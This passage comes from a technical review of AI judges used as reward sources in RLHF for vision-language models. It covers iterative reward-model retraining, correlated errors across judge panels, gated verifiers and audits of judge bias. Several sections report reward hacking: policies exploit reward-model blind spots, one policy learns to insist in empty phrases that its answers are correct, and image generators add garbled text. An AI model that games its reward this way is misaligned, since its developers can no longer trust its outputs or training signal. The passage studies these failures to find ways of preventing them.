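That strategy was also the baseline, so whenever the system sampled it, the judge compared two answers written in the same way. An even split of wins and losses raises its weight by 2% per round on average. The reported 48.4% is also hard to reconcile with the stated rule, under which a strategy that began with one eleventh of the weight and won all 16 rounds would reach about 26%. Most of the "visual" tasks were text descriptions, although a later experiment used real images.

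If the result holds up, it weakens the case for simply picking a judge from a different family, since that kind of judge produced the greater collapse. But evenly spread weights are not a sign of accurate judging, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad could produce them too. The experiment also could not detect the kind of self-preference that Koyama and colleagues found in captioning, because both answers in every comparison came from DeepSeek-chat. Liu recommends self-evaluation in one place and at least two judges from different families in another, and the data don't show which is better.

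### When later rounds learn from earlier ones

The calculations above kept the reward fixed from round to round, but many developers retrain the reward model on fresh labels for the policy's latest answers. This ought to help, because a reward model makes its worst mistakes on answers unlike those in its training data, and the new labels cover just those answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can still fail, because each policy update optimizes against the current reward model as if it were permanent.

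Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the policy's objective when the policy has parameters $\theta$ and the reward model has parameters $\phi$. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model that results from retraining on that policy's answers. By the chain rule, the full effect of a change in the policy is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

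The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, covers the policy's influence on its own future rewards. The policy's answers affect the data used to retrain the reward model, so different answers lead to a different reward model. Standard methods omit the second term.

One might expect a policy that takes account of its influence on the reward model to manipulate it. In this analysis it does the reverse, provided that the new labels are accurate. An overrated answer loses its advantage once someone labels it, so it is worth less in the long run than its current score suggests. A simplified form of the missing term makes this visible. It adds to each answer's reward the correction

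$$-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $U$ is the answer's true value, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the squared gradient measures how strongly retraining on the answer would change its score. Suppose the reward model gives the three-bicycle answer 0.9 when its true value is 0.5, and gives the correct answer 0.6 when its true value is 0.7. With $\gamma$ and the squared gradient both equal to 1, the corrected rewards are 0.5 and 0.7, and the correct answer wins.

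Without the correction, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. This may lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse", a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors. Their informal account of the loop is slightly different and more plausible. In that account, retraining may well correct the error the policy was exploiting, but by then the policy has moved to another region where the reward model is wrong.

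Their small simulations fit this second account. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, the true value peaked at one location, and a small neural network served as the reward model, retrained on the 50 most recent examples. Under ordinary iterative training, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away, while with the correction it reached the peak. But enlarging the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the problem without any correction. Keeping all past examples also brought the policy close to the peak, whereas keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. The collapse therefore depended on a reward model that was too small for its task or that lost what it had learned from earlier examples.

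The team also ran a test with language models, using Llama-3.2-1B as the policy and a frozen copy of it to supply the preference labels. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, then learned to imitate the one with the highest score. Another model compared the trained policies on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Leaving out ties, the policy trained with the correction beat the ordinary one in 63.2% of comparisons.

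That version had an unfair advantage over the ordinary method because only its correction used the labelling model's verdicts when choosing among the eight answers. A second version estimates the error from the reward model alone. If an answer's lead over a reference answer shrank at the last update, this version assumes the reward model had probably overrated that answer. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, so it won 54.6% of those that weren't ties. The benefit may be real, but it is small. Both results compare one trained policy with another, so they don't show that ordinary iterative training had made the answers worse than before.

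The analysis takes the new labels as the truth, a limitation that matters more when the judge is biased. In the language-model test, an answer's "true" value was based on the probability the frozen Llama model assigned to its text, which is much like the familiarity that may underlie self-preference. When labels come from a biased judge, $U$ in the correction represents the judge's preferences. A larger reward model, a complete history of past data and the correction itself would each make the reward match those preferences, including their bias, more closely.

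Some vision-language systems have the model produce its own labels. VisPlay trains one copy of a model to write questions about images and another to answer them, over several rounds and without human answers. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the estimated accuracy of VisPlay's self-made labels fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. The questions also got harder, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the answering model got worse. *VisPlay* (2025) reports that benchmark scores rose above those of the starting models.

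EvoLMM, a related system, rewards an answer according to how often it appears among five samples. Like repeated votes from a single judge, this filters out random slips but not consistent errors, so a misreading that the model makes nearly every time is rewarded.

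## When using several different judges reduces bias

Taking the majority of several votes from one judge removes random errors but not consistent ones, as the example of Judges A and B showed. *MR. Judge* (2025) improved a multimodal judge with such votes. To reduce consistent errors too, developers combine judges that differ in model family, training data or method. Whether this works depends on how much the judges' errors overlap.

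### What voting and averaging remove

Suppose three judges each choose the better answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and always err on the same pairs, their majority is also right 70% of the time, so two of the judges add nothing. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, covers judges who err independently. If each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as more judges are added.

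A biased judge can fail that condition on one kind of pair. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs where the more informative answer was better and on 26.3% of the others. If three judges had exactly these accuracies and otherwise independent errors, their majority would be right on 94.2% of the first kind and only 17.1% of the second. Overall accuracy would rise from 66.5% to about 69.5%, but the informativeness bias, measured as the gap between the two accuracies, would grow from 59 to 77 points. A model trained on the panel's labels would therefore learn the bias more consistently than one trained on a single judge's labels.

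For scores, the usual tool is the variance of the average. If $k$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of judges has error correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{k^2}\big[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big].$$

Independent judges would give $\sigma^2/k$, so the panel is worth only

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

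independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8.

| Judges | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 |

This number describes random variation around the judges' average error. It doesn't cover the average error itself. Take the biased score from the previous section, quality $q$ plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature $h$, and give each judge $j$ its own bonus $b_j$ and some noise $e_j$, so that its score is $s_j = q + b_j h + e_j$. With weights $w_j$ that sum to 1, the panel's score is

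$$\sum_j w_j s_j = q + \Big(\sum_j w_j b_j\Big) h + \sum_j w_j e_j.$$

Bonuses of +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 cancel in an equal average. But if every judge has the same bonus $b$, the panel has it too, whatever the weights and however many judges there are. If the bonuses are all positive but unequal, an average with positive weights keeps at least the smallest. (Negative weights could subtract the bias, but a developer would need trusted labels to find them.)

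With GRPO, averaging judges' scores can strengthen a bias they share. Suppose half of a large group of equally good answers contain extra detail, and each judge adds 0.1 for detail plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. With one judge, the detailed answers' advantages are on average 0.49 higher than the others'. With nine judges, the gap grows to 1.20, because averaging reduces the noise and GRPO then divides by a smaller standard deviation. Averaging would widen a real difference in quality in the same way, so it helps if the judges' shared preferences mostly reflect quality and hurts if they mostly reflect bias.

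### How often judges make the same mistakes

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed PoLL, a panel of smaller language models from different families, and reported that it outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, points out that the comparison was with the average individual judge, which a panel beats fairly easily, rather than with the best one, which is harder to beat.

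Kohli tested nine models from seven families. Three of the tasks involved natural language inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. On the main task, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

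The panel barely beat its best member on that task, 72.0% to 71.8%, and lost on the other two, 77.7% to 84.2% and 88.7% to 91.2%, and on RewardBench, a test of choosing between two answers, 92.7% to 95.5%. The comparison slightly favors the single judge, because a developer needs labels to know which judge is best. Still, removing any one of six judges from the nine-judge panel raised its accuracy on the main task. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes helped little, with the best stable method closing 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

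Choosing judges from different companies also helped little. Judges from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46.

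*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same pattern in over 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choice would give 33% and 12.7%, though even unrelated models would agree more often than that because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. A vision-language version of Llama and a related text-only model chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, which suggests that such a pair shouldn't be counted as two judges.

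*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs. The small open models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the six leading models were three versions of Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Mean accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
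| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The errors of leading and small models were barely correlated (0.07), so mixing the two doubled the effective number of judges. But the most accurate panel was still the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok, whose effective number was only 1.41. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate. It scored 71.3%, while the trio scored 68.0%, below the 71% average of its three members. A developer therefore can't choose a panel by its effective number alone.

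Wrong benchmark labels may explain part of the high correlation among strong judges. When a label is wrong, every judge that chooses correctly is counted as making the same error. If three independent judges each erred 5% of the time and 3% of the labels were wrong, their measured accuracy would be 92%, like the trio's, and their measured error correlation would be 0.33 even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping 10% of the labels raised the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23, but they ran that check on the small models, which make so many real errors that the false ones have little effect.

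Weighting judges' votes by confidence may not correct the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that they were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, though there were very few of these.

All of these measurements come from text. For judges that look at images, the closest evidence shows several biases running in the same direction in nearly every model tested. Zou and colleagues found a preference for informative answers in judges from different developers, and in Cai and colleagues' main test a plain justification made 12 of 14 judges more lenient towards wrong answers. A panel of those judges would have both biases. A panel is better suited to reducing self-preference, because each judge favours a different model.

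### Pomms: a weighted panel for image captions

Koyama and colleagues built such a panel, Pomms, from the 12 models whose self-preference they had measured with Philautia-Eval. They chose its members by sequential feature selection, which adds one model at a time according to how much it helps, and set the weights with a lightweight learner such as Elastic Net, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. They fitted the weights to 26,382 human-rated captions from the Nebula dataset and used a separate set of 3,298 to choose the members. Pomms therefore needs many human ratings but no labels for bias.

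The table shows the results as the panel grew. The judges saw no reference captions. Agreement with people is 100 times Kendall's $\tau_b$, which measures how similarly two raters rank the same items.

| Panel | Self-preference | Agreement, Nebula | Agreement, Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| + Eagle2 | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
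| + LLaVA-OneVision | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| + Qwen2.5-VL | 0.52 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
| + Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.42 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

The panel of five models had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Agreement with people rose by 0.3 points on Nebula and fell by 2.5 points on Flickr8k-Expert. Adding models did not always help. The second model, InternVL2.5, had the strongest self-preference and made the panel worse than GPT-4o alone. Adding a sixth model raised the self-preference score from 0.15 to 0.52.

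The figure of 0.15 makes the panel look less biased than it is, for two reasons. First, it is an overall score, and the panel's ratings of its own members' captions ranged from −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision to 0.67 for DeepSeek-VL2, so some bias remained both for and against its members. Second, and more importantly, Philautia-Eval measures how far a judge departs from the other judges. A weighted average of five of those judges will land near the middle even if all 12 overrate the same captions. The result is good evidence that Pomms dilutes each member's favouritism towards itself, but it doesn't show whether Pomms reduces biases the members share. A large reduction in shared biases would have increased the panel's agreement with people, which hardly changed.

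### Argos: different kinds of checks

Another way to reduce overlap is to combine checks that work differently. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a verifier called Argos. The policy learns to mark points in the image when its reasoning refers to an object. For each response, a multimodal model then selects the checks that apply:

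- The answer score, $R_{\mathrm{acc}}$, comes from an exact match, a numerical match within 5%, or a language model that compares the answer with the reference.
- The grounding score, $R_{\mathrm{spatial}}$, is the share of points that fall on the named object, according to an object detector and a segmentation model, which traces the object's outline. Videos get a similar check on the times of events.
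- The reasoning score, $R_{\mathrm{reasoning}}$, is the probability that a larger model gives to the policy's answer after reading its reasoning.

Argos doesn't simply average these. It gates them by correctness:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{acc}} & \text{if } R_{\mathrm{acc}} < \tau,\\[4pt] \dfrac{w_A R_{\mathrm{acc}} + w_G R_{\mathrm{spatial}} + w_R R_{\mathrm{reasoning}}}{w_A + w_G + w_R} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

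The team set $\tau$, $w_A$ and $w_G$ to 1 and $w_R$ to 0.1. In the bicycle example, a wrong count earns 0 regardless of the grounding and reasoning scores. A correct count earns 0.48 if those two scores are zero and 1 if they are perfect. As long as the answer check is sound, a bias in the grounding or reasoning check therefore can't give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. This is an advantage over averaging, where a misled judge's score can outweigh an accurate judge's.

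The gate offers less protection when every answer in a GRPO group is correct. The rewards then differ only in their grounding and reasoning scores, and GRPO rescales those differences, however small, to the same spread as in any other group. The gate also requires a reference answer, which open-ended questions lack.

In an ablation with about 1,500 training examples, Tan and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model and trained it with either all three scores or the answer score alone. Using all three gave better results on seven of eight benchmarks and an average gain of 1.0 point across all eight. The exception was CounterCurate, which tests left versus right and up versus down, where training on the answer score alone gave 82.5 against 81.9. In another small run, training on the answer score alone quickly made the policy's pointing less accurate. The benefit seems real but modest,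 and it comes from checking more things, so it is little guide to the effect of adding more judges of the same thing.

### Correcting, taking the lowest score and rotating

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a text-only method that tries to correct judges that disagree. It had ten models judge one another's answers and turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A small neural network then adjusts every comparison by setting how far it moves the ratings and how decisive a win it counts as. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt, which can indicate self-preference. The network is trained without human labels to pull each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

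On 100 new prompts with human labels, UDA cut the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the plain average of the ten uncorrected judges correlated at 0.89, so a developer who can run all ten gets closer to human ratings by averaging them.

Using agreement as the goal can make judges match people less well. In an ablation without the inputs about the judge's own answer, the network made the judges agree even more, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, below where it had started. The team calls this a false consensus. They also acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

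Taking the lowest score is more cautious than averaging. Suppose three judges give the three-bicycle answer 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50, and the correct answer 0.70 each. The wrong answer has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.70, but the correct answer has the higher minimum, 0.70 to 0.50. A single judge that overrates detail can't raise the minimum by itself, though one that underrates an answer can still lower it. If one judge gave the correct answer 0.40 for being terse, the wrong answer would win. The judges' scales must also match, because otherwise the strictest judge would usually set the reward. Taking the minimum doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, since a bonus that every judge gives raises the lowest score by the full amount.

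Rotating judges between rounds costs no more than using one. The formula for the best policy in the previous section shows when it works. If each round starts from the last round's policy as its new reference model, the factors multiply, and after one round each with judges A, B and C the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_A/\beta}\, e^{r_B/\beta}\, e^{r_C/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{3\bar r/\beta},$$

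where $\bar r$ is the average of the three scores. Three rounds with the averaged panel end in the same place. If only A gives a bonus of 0.2 for a feature, with $\beta = 0.1$, a feature that starts at 20% ends at 65% either way, compared with 99% after three rounds with A alone. If the developer keeps the original reference model throughout, each round's optimum depends only on that round's judge, so the final policy reflects whichever judge came last. In practice, kinds of answer that the policy gives up under one judge may not reappear for the next one to reward.

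### Training on one judge and on several

Most of the evidence for panels concerns how well they evaluate. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same vision-language policy once with a single AI judge and once with a panel, so it is unclear whether the gains in evaluation carry over to training. The closest experiments are not very encouraging.

*DRT* (2026) trained the same multimodal policy several times, each time with a different single judge. Rewards from two other model families correlated with those of the Qwen judge at 0.94 to 0.95, and the choice of judge hardly affected final accuracy. Averaging rewards from judges this similar would change little. The judges all worked from the same reference reasoning and rubric, which leaves less room for disagreement than an open-ended task would. They may also have agreed because their scores were all correct.

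The most direct comparison uses text. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator answers "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. When the policy evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to repeat its answer and to insist in empty phrases that it was correct.

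The researchers then averaged the policy's own verdict with those of three frozen models from other families. The reward became smoother, but the same collapse followed because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators scored highly. This happened even though averaging log-probabilities gives each evaluator something close to a veto. If three evaluators assign a 90% chance of correctness and the fourth assigns 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives 29%. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse.

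Hossain and colleagues used DPO to train 1.5-billion-parameter text models on preference pairs selected either by an ordinary majority vote of judges or by a rule that gives less weight to agreement between judges with similar errors. The rule reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.5%, but the resulting models were equally accurate at telling good answers from bad.

Hong and colleagues found that combining rewards only partly reduced reward hacking in image generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), the generator still added garbled text and drifted towards photorealism after training on a combination of rewards. Liu's experiment with prompting strategies had a contrary result, in which a judge from another model family led to more concentrated preferences than self-evaluation did.

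### What a panel costs

Cost is a minor objection to using several judges on a fixed preference dataset. At VLFeedback's price of $0.004 per instruction, GPT-4V's labels for all 82,400 instructions cost about $330, and five judges at the same price would cost about $1,650. In reinforcement learning, the developer pays for judging at every step. With 16 answers per question, a five-judge panel must produce 80 scores instead of 16, and the developer must keep five models running or pay for access to them. Koyama and colleagues list this expense as a limitation of Pomms and plan to train a single small model to imitate the panel. That model would be cheaper to run but would also learn the panel's remaining biases.

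Each extra judge also adds less. In Kohli's panel, the effective number of judges with five was 90% of that with all nine. The money spent on the other four may be better spent on human labels. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a text benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight large models matched human preferences 50.4% of the time when the advertising was unlabelled, about the same as the best single judge at 50.3%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences reached 55.8%.

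## How to audit a judge, its labels and the trained model

Someone has to check the results whether a developer uses one judge or several, but often nobody does. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 13 of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges had tested for bias.

An audit has to examine the judge, the labels and the trained model separately, because faults can enter at each stage. POVID's text shortcut came from the way GPT-4V rewrote the rejected answers, so no test of a judge would have revealed it. A judge that passes every test can still give bad rewards once the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the tests.

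### Why overall agreement can hide a bias

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that developers typically justify replacing human raters with an AI judge by citing how often the two agree. A judge can have a high agreement rate and still miss many errors. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of image generators' knowledge of the world, compared several AI judges with human annotators. GPT 5.5 agreed with the annotators on 91.3% of items but caught only 69.1% of the errors they had marked. The benchmark's other figures imply that about 21% of the items contained errors, so a judge that passed every item would have agreed with the annotators about 79% of the time.

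Agreement can also stay level while error detection gets worse. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, plausible explanations made judges more lenient towards both right and wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because gains on right answers offset most of the losses on wrong ones. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose.

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* found two judges in commercial use that almost always repeated their verdicts (test-retest reliability above 0.95) but had a position bias above 0.10.

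### Testing the judge

A more informative test makes one change whose correct effect on the verdict is known. MM-JudgeBias (Lee et al., April 2026) does this for judges that read images. It has 1,804 samples from 29 existing benchmarks, with about 200 for each of nine changes to the question, the image or both. The judge scores the same answer from 1 to 10 before and after the change.

Five of the changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. If $y$ is the original score and $\hat y$ the new one, bias-deviation is the fall as a share of the largest possible fall:

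$$\mathrm{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}\;\middle|\; y>1\right].$$

The other four changes should make no difference. For these, bias-conformity measures how little the score moves in either direction:

$$\mathrm{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\,10-y)}\right].$$

For both measures, 1 is ideal. Suppose a judge scores the answer "There are two bicycles" 9 with the original photograph and 8 after a black rectangle replaces it. The judge's bias-deviation is $(9-8)/(9-1) = 0.125$, which is poor because the image no longer supports the answer. If the score instead fell from 9 to 8 after a harmless change to the photograph, the judge's bias-conformity would be 0.875.

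The table gives the averages across 26 models, some of which Lee and colleagues tested both with and without extended reasoning.

| What changes | Unbiased result | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Black image replaces the real one | Score falls | 0.287 |
| Question removed | Score falls | 0.317 |
| Question removed and image blacked out | Score falls | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | Score falls | 0.976 |
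| Unrelated image | Score falls | 0.516 |
| Caption of the image added to the question | No change | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | No change | 0.905 |
| Image altered without changing its meaning | No change | 0.835 |
| Question or keywords written on the image | No change | 0.874 |

The judges almost always detected an unrelated question, but they often failed to detect a missing or unrelated image. With a black image, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.912, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning 0.680 and GPT-5.1 0.192. With an unrelated image, the same models scored 0.955, 0.959 and 0.296. It is worth running both tests, because Claude scored much lower than Gemini on the first but about the same on the second.

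The newest of these models date from late 2025, and the benchmark's public leaderboard listed nothing newer in June 2026, so a developer would have to rerun the tests on a current judge.

The average over all nine tests is hard to interpret. A judge that gave every answer the same score would average 0.44, and one that dropped its score to the minimum whenever anything changed would average at least 0.56. GPT-5.1's average of 0.616 is not far above either. Bias-deviation also ignores rises in score, so random variation alone pushes it above zero. The benchmark covers only judges that score one answer at a time, whereas many preference datasets come from comparisons between answers.

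Lee and colleagues also let three judges decline to score. Qwen3-VL-8B declined on 26.1% of samples. Excluding those samples lowered its average on the three tests that removed the question, the image or both from 0.377 to 0.176. The lower figure probably understates the judge's ability, since declining to score an answer without its image is sensible.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested some newer judges on pictures of an agent moving through a simple grid world. The judges decided whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers paired each successful run with one in which a small change to the world made the same actions fail. They showed each run both as one composite picture and as separate images.

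GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both formats every time, but only because it nearly always answered "failure". It accepted 6% of the successful runs. Qwen3-235B accepted 67% of them, but in those cases it never rejected the matching failed run. Gemini 3 Flash judged both runs correctly in 67% of pairs. The percentages suggest only about 18 pairs per model, far too few for a ranking, and several models had trouble reading the grid. The paired design is still worth copying, because a judge that always gives the same verdict can pass a test that makes only harmless changes.

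A changed verdict doesn't prove that the judge understood the image, either. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) had judges label sentences with and without a picture illustrating one sense of the sentence. If the picture's content had no effect on a judge, about half of its changed labels should have moved towards that sense. The share was below 40% for six judges and above 50% for only one. The pictures seem to have changed most judges' labels without helping them recognise the illustrated sense.

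Khanbayov and Kurban offer a way to find out why a judge fails to react to an edited image. Let $D$ be how often the judge ranks a correct explanation above a false one on the original image, $G$ its grounding score and $H$ how often a harmless re-encoding changes its verdict. If each verdict depends on a single visual detail, then $D - G - H$ is how much less accurately the judge reads the edited image than the original. This drop was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Gemini-3.5-Flash. Because the two drops are nearly equal, GPT-4o's much lower grounding score came mainly from reading the original images less accurately than Gemini-3.5-Flash did.

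To measure style bias, a developer can write pairs of answers that differ in style but not in quality, so that any consistent preference is a bias. Soumik did this for text judges in *Judging the Judges*, a different study from the chart study of the same name in an earlier section. The bias score was the rate at which a judge preferred one style minus the rate at which it preferred the other. When answers with headings and lists were compared with plain prose, the score ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across five judges. Soumik also checked whether the formatting made the answers better. Two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, whereas four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

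### Calibrating a judge with human labels

A developer who finds a bias can try to correct the judge's confidence. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) does this for text-only judges. Let $f(X)$ be the judge's stated probability that the first answer in pair $X$ is better, and let $Y$ be 1 if a person prefers that answer and 0 otherwise. For a group of pairs $g$, such as those in which the first answer is longer, the bias is the largest average error in any band of confidence $I$:

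$$\mathrm{bias}_g(f) = \max_I \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y - f(X) \mid X \in g,\ f(X) \in I\big]\Big|.$$

A judge can look calibrated overall and still be biased by length, because opposite errors cancel in the total. Suppose a judge gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred in each of 200 pairs, and people prefer it in 160. If people prefer the first answer in only 60 of the 100 pairs where it is longer, and in all 100 pairs where it is shorter, the judge's estimate is 0.20 too high when the first answer is longer and 0.20 too low when it is shorter.

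CaLLM turns the answers into numerical vectors and uses human-labelled pairs to learn where the judge's confidence is consistently too high or too low. It doesn't need a list of suspected biases. Across five datasets, the median reduction in error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, and accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Specifying which groups to check cut the remaining length error by about a third.

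CaLLM needs many labels. After calibration, the largest error for position was 2.8% on a dataset with 73,900 comparisons but 13.4% on one with 709. Sampling noise also inflates the second figure. CaLLM gives rare groups little protection. It also calibrates the judge to people's choices, so a bias that people share will remain. For a multimodal judge, the vectors would have to represent the image as well, because text vectors alone can't show which answers contradict it.

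### Using one model to check another's reasoning

A second model can instead read the judge's reasoning and give the final verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, July 2026) tested this, again only on text, by adding misleading cues to exam questions, such as a claim that most people had chosen a wrong option. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and a second model then saw the question and Qwen's reasoning and answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the four kinds of cue.

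| Second model | Majority cue, alone | Majority cue, checking Qwen | User's opinion, alone | User's opinion, checking Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen only) | 83.0 | – | 65.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 88.7 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5 | 40.0 | 88.0 | 71.5 |

Kimi was the best at resisting the majority cue when it answered alone but the worst at checking Qwen's answers. Qwen got 83% right and the pair only 40%, so at least 43% of all answers must have changed from right to wrong. Anyone who adds a checking model should count the right verdicts it makes wrong as well as the wrong ones it corrects.

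Choosing the checker separately for each kind of cue gave 88.4% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o checked everything and 80.5% for Qwen alone. But Kimi alone averaged 88.6% over the four cues on the full set of questions, so replacing Qwen with Kimi would have worked about as well with half the calls. Wang and colleagues had in mind a developer who can't replace the judge. Their method also requires knowing in advance which cue is present, and each figure in the table is based on 200 questions and has no confidence interval.

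### Testing the labels

An audit of labels can begin without a judge, by testing how well things that shouldn't matter predict the labels. *Style over Substance*, from July 2026, did this for a dataset in which people watched a video and chose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. A simple logistic regression given only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them scored 65.8 out of 100 on weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter judge given the descriptions, the video and the sound scored 66.8.

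The shortcut depends mainly on which model wrote each description. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and their win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Choosing the description from the model with the higher win rate matched the human label in 66% of pairs. A judge can exploit this without being given the models' names, because a basic text classifier could identify the model from the wording 99.5% of the time.

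The researchers then controlled for style in several ways. On the 310 pairs with descriptions of nearly equal length, the regression scored 64.4 and the audio-visual judge 65.3, so length was not the main cue. A regression that used only the authors' names scored 65.5, but shuffling the names lowered its score to 47.3. The researchers also trained a reward model with separate parts for content, length and authorship, and penalised the content part for correlating with the other two. The text model's content part alone scored 50.5, about the same as guessing. The researchers acknowledge that this test may be too harsh, because it also removes any real quality that goes with a model's style.

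On the 552 pairs where people chose the model that usually loses, the trained judges sided with the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time. Label noise could account for some of this. If the usual winner really were better in 80% of all pairs and annotators made random mistakes in 20%, half the labels in this group would be wrong, and a perfect judge would match only half of them. Most of the labels came from a single annotator, so the obvious next check would be to have several people relabel these pairs.

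To reduce such shortcuts in human labels, the researchers recommend balancing wins within each pair of models and matching response lengths. A reward model may not use a cue even if it predicts the labels. Shortcut-failure degradation is meant to measure whether it does.

Cues often overlap, as when a strong model also writes long answers. A mixed-effects regression can estimate their influence together. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, applied one in August to 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, using both human preferences and the verdicts of four text-only judges. In simplified form, the model is

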